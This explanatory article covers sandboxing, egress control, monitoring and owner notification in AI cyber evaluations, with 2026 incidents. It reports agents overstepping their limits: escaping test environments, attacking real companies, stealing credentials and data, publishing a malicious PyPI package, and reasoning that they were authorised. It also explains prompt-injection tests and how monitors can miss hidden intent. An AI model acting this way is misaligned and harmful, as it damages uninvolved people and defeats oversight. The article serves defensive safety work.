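# Sandboxed testing and advance notice to system owners in AI security research

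## When AI research touches other people's systems

AI security research covers how attackers can make an AI system misbehave and what damage an AI system can do when someone uses it to attack. Most of this work stays on the researchers' own computers, but some involves other people's systems, either because the AI system being studied belongs to another organisation or because it can act over the internet on anyone's machines. Two common safeguards for such work are running the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside, and telling a system's owner about the test before it starts.

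In 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged that their models had accessed real computer systems without authorisation during research or security evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026). An open letter with 499 signatures then called on developers and testers to keep models with hacking ability off the internet by default, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Three US agencies published voluntary practices for such tests on 16 October, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

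### Two kinds of research

Some researchers test AI systems that someone else operates. In July 2025, specialists from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, and found two. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the flaws could, under certain circumstances, have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. A careless test could have harmed OpenAI's live service and the people using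 it, and OpenAI had agreed to the testing.

Other researchers test what an AI agent can do, and outside systems are involved only because the agent might touch them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether agents can break into simulated company networks. In the evaluation described in its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI left the internet connection open so that the agents could download the tools they needed. AISI owned the simulated network and had the model developers' cooperation, but it did not own the other systems on the internet.

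AI agents are harder to confine than the tools security testers are used to. An agent is a language model with a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. It picks a step, observes the result and picks the next, and Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* points out that its plan may change with whatever it encounters. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) contrasts agents with older tools such as Nessus, which scans for known weaknesses, and Metasploit, which delivers ready-made exploits. A tester can list everything those programs might do, and their configuration fixes their targets. An agent is given an abstract goal and can even pick up a new target as it works, for example if a website it scans contains text instructing it to attack a different website.

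A researcher who probes ChatGPT Agent knows whom to ask, but one who runs a capable agent that can reach the open internet can't list the system owners in advance, because the agent chooses which systems to access.

### How a cyber evaluation runs

A cyber evaluation measures how much of a computer attack an AI model can carry out. The model itself only produces text, so evaluators connect it to a program, called a scaffold or harness, that passes the model's commands to real tools and returns the output. They then write a prompt that sets the task and let the model work.

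The most common task is the capture-the-flag exercise, which comes from security competitions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a version with an invented scenario, in which the prompt tells the model that another machine on the network holds a secret, called the "flag". The model has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag, using any method. Scoring is easy because the agent either produces the right string or doesn't. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 such tasks at professional level. Anthropic began its cyber evaluations with it in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which British, European and Australian government evaluators also ran it.

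For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), researchers wrote six variants of the prompt for one agent, with adjustments for common failures such as falling for decoy flags, and reported the results of the best variant. Some of the challenges were files that the agent could open in a directory, while others ran as services on a separate server that the agent had to connect to. This arrangement is common, so even a modest exercise may need a working network connection, and somebody has to decide what else the agent can reach through it.

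Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion involves a sequence of dozens of steps across many machines. To test this, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network of several computers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a range that imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Counting steps gives partial credit for unfinished attempts, unlike checking for a flag. Running many agents on many such networks requires its own infrastructure, and *AgentCyberRange* (2026) includes a pipeline that fits different agents to a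 common interface and checks their results automatically.

Each run leaves a transcript of the agent's commands, the responses it received, and often the model's written reasoning. Evaluators read transcripts to see why an agent failed or whether it succeeded by cheating. AISI has combined automated scanning with expert review. A transcript read the next day is good evidence, but by then it is too late to stop anything the agent did during the run.

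Developers also switch off misuse filters for these tests. These filters, often called classifiers, usually block dangerous requests and outputs in public AI products. If a filter stops an agent at the third of 32 steps, the evaluator can't tell how the agent would have handled the other 29. Happe and colleagues also note from providers' own abuse reports that filters get bypassed in practice, so a developer wants to know what a model could do if they failed. AISI, as a trusted partner, can have the filters disabled. CAISI often receives models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

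Anthropic distinguishes between removing a model's classifiers, which leaves its safety training in place, and using a "helpful-only" version, which also lacks that training. Testing without the usual safeguards gives a better measure of the model's full capability, but it makes safety depend more on the sandbox. Anthropic says such testing is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

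### Isolation, notice and consent

Sandboxing is meant to stop the effects of a test from spreading. A typical declaration appears in *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of coding agents as penetration testers (people who break into systems with permission, to find weaknesses). It states that all experiments ran in isolated, purpose-built software containers and involved no production systems or third-party services, and that anyone using the methods elsewhere should have authorisation with an explicit written scope. *PentestEval* (2025) contains nearly the same statement.

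Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers that present autonomous hacking agents and found that 91% described at least one control protecting the experiment, while 33% described more than one. The 91% slightly overstates how well the experiments were protected, because it includes sandboxes, virtual machines and human confirmation of the agent's actions, but also limits on targets written into the prompt, which the model may not follow. In four of the papers, the agents reached across the public internet to a practice system set up for such attacks. Happe and Cito still marked those papers as candidates for ethics review, because an accident on the way could affect someone unrelated.

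A sandbox can protect the researchers' systems without protecting anyone else's. AISI used virtual machines to separate its agents from the rest of its infrastructure but left them free to reach the internet, so the sandbox did nothing to protect other people's servers.

Pre-notification means telling a system owner about a test before it starts. It is meant to prevent surprise, not to make the test itself less disruptive. An owner who knows that unusual traffic will arrive on Tuesday can make backups, watch the logs, call the researchers if something breaks, and avoid mistaking the test for a real intrusion.

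Consent is permission from someone entitled to give it. It is meant to prevent tests the owner does not want, and it lets the owner attach conditions, which penetration testers write down as rules of engagement. Permission covers particular acts. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of an organisation that may allow a purchasing agent to compare offers but not to place an order.

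People confuse notice with consent, probably because both start with an email to the system's owner. A researcher who writes "We will test your checkout page on Tuesday" has already decided to run the test. Asking "May we test it?" instead lets the owner decide, and no reply counts as a refusal. An owner who doesn't reply to a notice may have no objection, or may not have opened the email.

Researchers can give advance notice only if they know which system owners to contact. They can't know this when an agent might reach any system, so capability testing relies heavily on isolation.

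### One test run four ways

Suppose a team wants to know whether a shopping agent, which searches an online shop and buys things for its user, obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. It works because the agent takes in the user's request and the page's contents together and cannot reliably treat the request as an order and the page as data. The people who could plant such instructions include reviewers, sellers and advertisers. An attacker may want to take over the agent's actions or only to influence the outcome. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) gives an example of the second, in which a seller gets the agent to buy a copy of a well-known watch.

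The team decides to hide one sentence in a product review, telling the agent to buy a different product, and to count how often the agent buys it. The team runs the agent itself and can set up the rest of the test in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who could be harmed | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy of the shop | Nobody outside the team, provided the copy and the agent have no route to real systems | How often the agent obeys, for as many attacks as the team cares to try |
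| The live shop, with permission | Shoppers and sellers who come across the planted review; also the shop, which has accepted the risk | The same for a narrower set of attacks, plus whether the shop's own filters catch the text |
| The live shop, after notice only | The same shoppers and sellers, and a shop that never agreed | Whether the agent obeys, if the shop leaves the test alone |
| The live shop, with neither | All of these, with shop staff chasing a supposed attacker; the team may lose its accounts or face legal action | Whether the agent obeys, and whether an unwarned shop notices |

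In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on OneStopMarket, a working imitation of an online shop, from search to checkout. They hid instructions only where an ordinary reviewer or seller could have written them. They tested two agent programs, each with two models (GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash), in 3,168 attacked runs. The hidden instructions succeeded in between 41.67% and 68.59% of cases, depending on the set-up. Using a copy reduced harm and also let the team test attacks that would be unethical to try on real customers, such as leaking payment data and maliciously cancelling orders.

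A sandbox also lets researchers repeat a test under the same conditions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a test on WebShop, a simulated shop stocked with about 1.2 million products scraped from the web. The researchers first noted which products the agent found without interference, then added a malicious review. They counted the attack as successful when the agent visited the right product's page but chose something else. That comparison needs the same shop both times, and on a live site prices and stock change between runs.

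Permission from the live shop helps, but the shop can't consent on behalf of its sellers or users. It can set up a dummy product, keep it out of public search, and cancel the test orders afterwards. Otherwise, other shoppers' agents will also read the planted review, and at success rates close to those above, some will buy the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues sorted harm by who bears it and found that attacks aimed at sellers were the most likely to succeed. Attacks aimed at users worked about half the time and mostly left the shopping task intact, so the shopper might never notice.

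Notifying the shop without getting its permission can also weaken the research. If the shop quietly deletes the review, the agent may behave well because it resisted the instruction or because it never saw it, and the team may be unable to tell which. An unannounced test avoids that problem and shows whether the shop's defences work when nobody expects a test, but the team set out to study the agent. If the team also wants to study the defences, the shop's management can agree to the test without telling its staff.

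Real projects do move between these arrangements. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested agents on a live website without consent, then on a copy, then on the live site with consent, within a week in October 2026. The example has so far assumed that the team runs the shopping agent itself. If the agent is a commercial product, its operator is another system owner, and even the test on a private copy of the shop probes someone else's AI system.

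## How a sandbox for testing AI agents is built

A test, such as the one on a private copy of the shop, needs several layers of protection to isolate it from real systems. These layers confine the agent to a disposable machine, restrict what its accounts can do and where its traffic can go, and let people watch the run and stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that if one layer fails, the others can still prevent harm, limit it, or alert staff in time to step in.

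Official guidance on building such environments appeared in Australia and the United States in autumn 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. It covers higher-risk tests, which are those when an agent can run code or has tools, credentials or network access, or when testers have reduced or disabled the model's own safeguards. ASD wrote it mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests.

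The American document of 16 October comes from the standards body NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), the intelligence agency NSA (National Security Agency) and the cyber defence agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). It uses "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI". President Trump had ordered the executive branch to make that substitution, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). The document therefore calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

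The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies set out ten practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting. The agencies are concerned with what they call an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, compromising the limits on its task or the means of human oversight. The practices on preparation and detection are the most relevant to building a sandbox.

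### Isolating the machine

Of the ways to confine an agent's commands, a container takes the least computing power. A container is a group of programs that the operating system separates from everything else on the computer. These programs can use only the files, devices and other resources that the operator has assigned to the container, which stops an agent from reading the researchers' other work or altering the computer. The separation depends on the kernel, the central part of the operating system, which the container shares with every other program on the computer. A flaw in the kernel can undo the separation, and so can a careless setting that gives the container a folder or a privilege it doesn't need.

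A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. An agent that takes complete control of that operating system still controls only the simulation. The separation depends on the hypervisor, the program that runs the simulation. A hypervisor usually exposes less to attack than a whole kernel does, but it can also have flaws. In its research systems, OpenAI uses sandboxes to restrict the model's privileges and virtual machines to isolate the work further from the underlying computer. It also cuts the entire cluster of computers off from the internet.

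The amount of isolation a sandbox needs depends on the agent, so it can change with each new model. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests that measures whether agents can break out of containers. A team can use a model's results to help decide whether to test it in a container or a virtual machine.

### Single-use machines

The American agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. The operator creates a new machine from a stored template for each run and deletes it afterwards, along with anything the agent installed, changed or left on it. This also makes the test results more reliable, because an agent can't use notes or a half-finished attack from the previous run.

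Deleting the virtual machine between runs clears what an agent left behind only if the agent couldn't leave anything elsewhere. In the AISI evaluation that went wrong in July 2026, one agent posted messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used them. Deleting every virtual machine between runs would not have removed the messages, accounts or files. A shared folder inside the sandbox would cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

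Deletion also destroys evidence. The American agencies ask operators to preserve the model and its environment as far as an investigation needs them. A team that uses disposable machines should therefore copy the logs during the run to storage the agent can't reach, and be able to suspend deletion when something looks wrong.

### Accounts and credentials

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens a program uses to prove whom it is acting for. An agent often needs a few, for example to fetch its task files. If one of them also gives access to the team's cloud storage, an agent that finds it can act there as the team. Isolating the machine won't prevent this, because the storage service accepts a valid key from any machine that can connect to it.

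Using separate accounts only for the test limits the damage to the test. ASD advises operators to limit permissions and to use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. A key that expires when the run ends is of little use to someone who finds it in a log a week later. Narrow permissions probably matter more than early expiry, though, since an agent can do a lot in the hour before a key expires.

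Building a secure sandbox depends on the team knowing what information and credentials the agent can find inside it. AISI once put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. AISI reports that, despite its initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the organisation's research. The agent learned all this from inside the sandbox, and an environment that exposes such details may also expose access keys. AISI's engineers have since used advanced models to search the platform for misconfigurations.

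The American agencies are particularly concerned about two kinds of access. One is any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model outside all of the sandbox's controls. The other is unmonitored inference, which means running a model where nobody is checking what it does. An agent could pass work to a second, unmonitored model, and that work would not appear in the testers' transcript.

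Separate accounts also help the people who defend the organisation's network. Security Arsenal, a security company, recommends that all test traffic come from labelled identities and sections of the network reserved for testing, so that analysts can tell an authorised test from a real intrusion.

### Controlling what leaves

Controlling egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox, matters most for people outside the test. In July, AISI's agents reached real people and organisations without breaking out of their virtual machines.

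The simplest control is to give the agent no network connection. Some operating systems can block a program from opening one, so there is no traffic for a firewall to inspect. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that Anthropic now requires outside organisations that test its models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to keep the models in isolated systems with no internet access by default, check those systems before testing begins, and monitor the models throughout.

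If a test needs a connection, the American agencies advise a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway. The gateway is a machine that all outgoing traffic must pass through. It blocks requests to any destination not on the allowlist and keeps a record. If the gateway used a list of forbidden destinations instead, an agent could still reach any destination the operator had not foreseen.

An allowlist works better when its entries are narrow. AISI's agents needed to download tools, so an allowlist for them would naturally include a code-sharing site. But such a site may also let visitors open accounts, post messages and propose changes to other people's software, and AISI's agents did all three on GitHub. A safer rule would permit particular downloads from the site and refuse any request that sends or changes something. Security Arsenal suggests passing the agent's tool calls through a broker,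 a program that restricts the calls to permitted targets, limits their rate and blocks a list of forbidden actions. Unlike a simple firewall, which can check only where traffic is going, a broker can check what the agent is trying to do.

AISI already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and decided after the incident to add them to its cyber ranges. Its staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI announced on 1 October that it had tightened these controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. Several AISI teams worked on these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security authority. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in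 the meantime and resumed most of its evaluation work the week of the announcement.

### Watching the run

A live monitor can stop an action before it happens. It does this in the harness, where software can examine each command and block it.

Anthropic has built a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or has unexpectedly obtained internet access. If so, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

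Ordinary network monitoring can catch a connection to an unexpected address, but it is less useful for judging whether a permitted action fits the task. For that, developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning text where it plans them. This method depends on the reasoning text being informative. In OpenAI's comparison, a model that leaves its intention to cheat out of the text is harder to catch than one that states it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so a monitor that works on this year's model may miss more on the next.

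The American agencies also ask operators to define each agent's security boundaries and permitted actions, so that the monitor has a standard to judge by. This takes some thought in a cyber test, because the agent is supposed to attack things, and most of what it does would look alarming on an office network. The agencies also want operators to red-team their monitors, which means having both people and AI systems attack them to find out what they miss.

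### Stopping it

An alert is useful only if someone can act on it. A proper shutdown ends the agent's program, cuts the machine's connections and revokes its credentials. Ending the program alone may not be enough, because a command the agent has already started can keep running after the model stops producing text. The shutdown controls must also be outside the agent's machine, where the agent can't change them.

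ASD tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and to make sure operators can isolate systems or stop testing when needed. According to The Vanguard USA, the American agencies call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, control failures, and monitor outages or tampering. If the monitoring software crashes, a well-designed sandbox halts the run until someone fixes the software.

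Teams have to judge how much of this to automate. AISI's staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, which is quick for people, but an agent can do a lot in that time. An automatic stop is faster, but it will sometimes halt a legitimate run because an authorised attack resembles an unauthorised one, and the team then has to repeat the work. Repeating a few runs seems acceptable when the agent has any route to the outside, though neither kind of stop can recall a message that has already been sent.

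### Why instructions are not a barrier

ASD cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to keep an agent within its limits. An instruction in a prompt helps only if the model follows it on every run, even when breaking it would bring the goal closer. A firewall rule blocks a connection regardless of how the agent interprets its task.

A few trial runs without out-of-scope actions are weak evidence that an agent will stay in scope. AISI found such actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If each run independently carried that risk, five trial runs would show no out-of-scope actions about two-thirds of the time. The true rate varies between models, and AISI's agents were not explicitly told to stay off the open internet, so the calculation illustrates the limits of small samples more than it measures how well prompts work.

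AISI had left that instruction out because it seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. AISI now recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and that they limit in advance how far it could get. OpenAI similarly relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least certain how a model will behave, and gives more weight to the model's own alignment as the model moves into wider use.

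Clear limits in the prompt are still worth writing. From them the agent can learn what the testers want, and the testers can distinguish an agent that ignored a limit from one that was never given one.

### Standing in for the outside world

An agent without internet access can't reach the services it would normally use, so testers build mock services, which are programs that imitate the real ones closely enough for the test. A mock payment page might accept a card number and return a receipt without charging anyone, and a mock mail server can store messages instead of delivering them. The testers can then read everything the agent sent. But a mock does only what its builders thought to include, so an agent that tries anything else gets an error the real service might not have given.

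OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with a cached version of the web instead of the live one. In its statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company calls this an "offline world" in which models can still learn to browse, search and use applications. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that OpenAI also uses simulated internet environments. Agents can communicate only with other agents that are authorised.

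A stored page gives an agent the same information as the original, but any comment or form the agent submits reaches nobody. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. Whether offline tests are realistic enough is a separate dispute. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October, after a pause in September, and plans to keep the models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". It has not said what those safeguards would be.

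Agents that write or run software also need packages, the ready-made code that programmers normally download from public collections. A package mirror is a local copy of such a collection. The safest kind is a fixed set of packages that the team loads before the run, after which the mirror has no outside connection. A caching proxy is more convenient because it fetches a package from the internet the first time someone asks for it and keeps a copy. But the proxy must have internet access, and the agent must be able to send it requests.

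OpenAI's models got out through a package cache of that kind in July, according to Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*. The same risk applies to anything else the sandbox needs from outside, such as services that supply updates, receive logs or check passwords. Traffic to and from these services is allowed across the boundary, and a flaw in the software that handles it can open a way out. Even looking up a web address can involve a request to an outside server.

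OpenAI still needs such connections for some of its monitoring and testing, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. After July it kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then stress-tested these connections, found weaknesses in almost every one, and responded by patching the software and tightening the restrictions. Testers should therefore list every dependency, remove those the test doesn't need, and treat the remaining services as part of the sandbox's boundary, with prompt security updates and monitoring for each.

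### Invented names

A cyber range needs a target, and testers usually invent one, such as a freight company with a plausible web address ending in ".com". Inside the sandbox, the address leads to a machine that the testers built. But someone else may well have chosen the same name. If the sandbox turns out to have a route to the internet, the address may lead to a real company, which the agent has been instructed to break into. Checking beforehand whether the name is in use protects that company if the sandbox's other safeguards fail.

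Testers can avoid the problem with addresses that end in ".example", ".test" or ".invalid", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. But these endings look artificial, which may lead an agent to treat the task differently. A team that wants a realistic address can register one and keep it for as long as anyone might run the test.

Invented package names need the same care. If a task mentions an invented package and the agent can reach a public package registry, it may download a stranger's code with that name. Even if the name is free now, someone could register it later. An agent that can publish packages could also upload harmful code under that name, and other people could install it. The team should search domain records and public package registries for every invented name in the prompt, the task files and the fake emails, and repeat the search before each new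 series of runs. It should also check invented usernames and email addresses, which may belong to real people.

Diario TI proposes making tests more realistic in stages. Testers would start with simulated networks, replica services and synthetic targets, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval.

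### Checks before a run

A sandbox whose design looks sound can still be misconfigured. ASD recommends threat modelling, or working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. The American agencies want operators to test and red-team their controls before relying on them. They also say operators should use AI systems as the attackers only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. A practical check based on this guidance and what AISI learned has five steps.

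1. Try every path out from inside. A tester logs in with the agent's own account and tools, because an administrator's account may have different permissions, and tries to reach an outside server that the team controls. The tester does this directly and then through each permitted dependency. Using the team's own server matters, since a stranger would otherwise receive the traffic if the sandbox leaked. Security Arsenal recommends automating the check, so that a process inside the sandbox periodically tries to contact an outside beacon and an internal decoy, and alerts a person if it reaches either against policy. This catches a setting that someone changes halfway through.

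2. Compare the prompt with the environment. Everything the prompt states about the network, the targets and the tools should be true of the machine as it stands that day. If the prompt describes every target as simulated, an agent that reaches a real server has a reason to treat it as part of the exercise. In a number of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.

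3. Solve the task as intended. A person or a prepared script completes it from inside the sandbox, with only the access the agent will have. AISI is adding checks like this because it has good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions. That explains only part of what happened, since some of its agents went out of scope even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. This step should come after the team has locked down the network, because closing a connection can also remove a tool that the solution requires. Faulty tasks are fairly common: Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training exercises for problems, Dey reports, including some in which a model could earn its reward without doing the task.

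4. Place decoy markers. Security engineers call them canaries. One might be a fake password in a folder outside the agent's permitted area, or a server that no part of the task requires. No legitimate step touches it, so any use of it shows that an agent has gone beyond the boundary. The American agencies suggest canaries for this purpose. The testers should trigger each one themselves to confirm that the alert reaches somebody.

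5. Test the stop. The team starts a harmless run, triggers the shutdown and times it. It then confirms that the agent's programs have ended, the connections are closed and the credentials no longer work. A second trial, with the monitor switched off, shows whether the run halts when nobody is watching.

The results hold only until someone changes the sandbox or puts a more capable model into it. After an incident, the American agencies want operators to confirm that the monitors, logs, egress allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. The agencies also recommend bringing in independent auditors, and starting or resuming a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

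OpenAI said in August 2026 that meeting its raised standards for training and test environments had required substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delays to its research. A university group with two engineers can't do that much engineering, but it can run the five checks and keep the sandbox disconnected from the internet. The American practices are voluntary, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

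## How AI tests reached real organisations in 2026

The AI agents that reached outsiders' systems in 2026 got onto the internet in different ways. Anthropic's models used a connection the testers believed was closed. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, and OpenAI's agents broke through the controls meant to keep them in. Testing for internet access from inside the sandbox would have exposed Anthropic's problem. OpenAI's sandbox might well have passed the same test, because its agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about.

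The Google and Meta cases that Tom's Guide reports also count as test incidents, but it doesn't describe them in enough detail to show how the agents got out.

### A connection nobody knew was open

Anthropic runs some of its cyber evaluations in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests unreleased AI models for security risks. The affected tasks were capture-the-flag exercises against fictional companies. The prompts told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

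Anthropic began checking for such problems on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents in six runs, the earliest dating from April. On Monday 27 July it told Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

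The review had missed some transcripts. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it had found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training logs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and nothing else as serious. By then Anthropic had notified every affected party, though the system owner in the January case learned of it more than six months after the incident.

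Four of the seven runs attacked the same company because its domain matched the invented company name used in the test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the task, in which the model helps a malicious employee get sensitive data out of a medium-sized company's database. Irregular usually checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but says it missed this match because the domain was not widely known.

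In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the simulated target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else the fictional company owned and found the real company. It downloaded all the users' email addresses, read their data, deleted one account and collected chat histories, and it stopped only when the company's system no longer responded. Over the four runs, Claude took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In July, Anthropic considered this incident's impact the most serious of the three it then knew about.

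Opus 4.7 found accounts at the company with names such as "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left them there. Irregular confirms that the problem involved several of its customers and that different models targeted the domain.

Claude Mythos 5 harmed people who were not mentioned in its task. It found a document in the simulated company's files saying that an employee would regularly install a certain Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the agent set out to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it thought it needed a phone number to get an email address. It tried to find money to pay for a phone number, failed, and eventually registered with a free email provider.

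Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after it appeared. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to scan them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter the vendor's live database. The agent was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

An unreleased research model lost its target machine when the environment automatically shut it down after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet in search of it. It broke into one company's systems using well-known techniques, downloaded files and left a script for controlling the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

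In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut itself off from its target by giving the target the same network address as another machine. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. It tried to abandon the task seven more times. Between attempts, it reached the internet and gained access to a stranger's machine, where it collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. It ran until it reached its token limit.

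In three of the four incidents, the agent went outside the test environment after getting stuck on its assigned task, and in two of those the target was no longer there. The agents had a reason to look elsewhere because the tasks were broken, and the open connection let them do so. Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and nobody intervened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had been relying largely on the configuration of the environment as its single layer of defence. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

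### How the models treated signs that the targets were real

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been told there was no internet, so it mistook real systems for simulated ones. The company also found it somewhat reassuring that the research model, the newest of the three involved, had stopped without prompting. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

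The change came from experiments on the transcripts. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in its run, sometimes after editing what it had just seen, and counted how often it did the same thing. They also paused runs to ask the model what it thought it was doing.

| Model | How it read the signs | What it did in the incident | What happened in re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Accepted that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise | Carried on until it lost access | It engaged the company's site in about 69% of unedited re-runs, 23% when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and none when the operator forbade it |
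| Mythos 5 | Explained nearly all of them as features of an elaborate simulation | Carried on until the session timed out | Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference; a flat statement that the host was real stopped it uploading the package by its original route |
| Internal research model | Ran tests, wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the internet, and later recognised a real company | Stopped the attack | It stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of re-runs from the moment of recognition |

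Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company was real but wrongly concluded that it had permission to access the system. When researchers asked, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. It treated the fact that the company had the right name and was reachable from the exercise as permission. It raised the question of ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of re-runs. But when researchers asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's live system, it conceded every time that nobody had.

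The Mythos 5 case worries Anthropic most. Early in the run, the model reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. In the same passage it decided that the internet was probably simulated, and it never seriously reconsidered. It took the 2026 date on the systems as a sign that they were staged. Anthropic later showed the outputs from the run, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way. It could recognise the evidence when it saw each output separately, but not after hours of work on a plan that depended on the evidence being fake.

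The research model stopped in only one of 18 re-runs, so its good behaviour in the original run now looks partly like luck, though it might still have stopped later. It was less persistent than Mythos 5 in other ways. When researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A working exit seems a simple precaution, given what happened in the January run without one.

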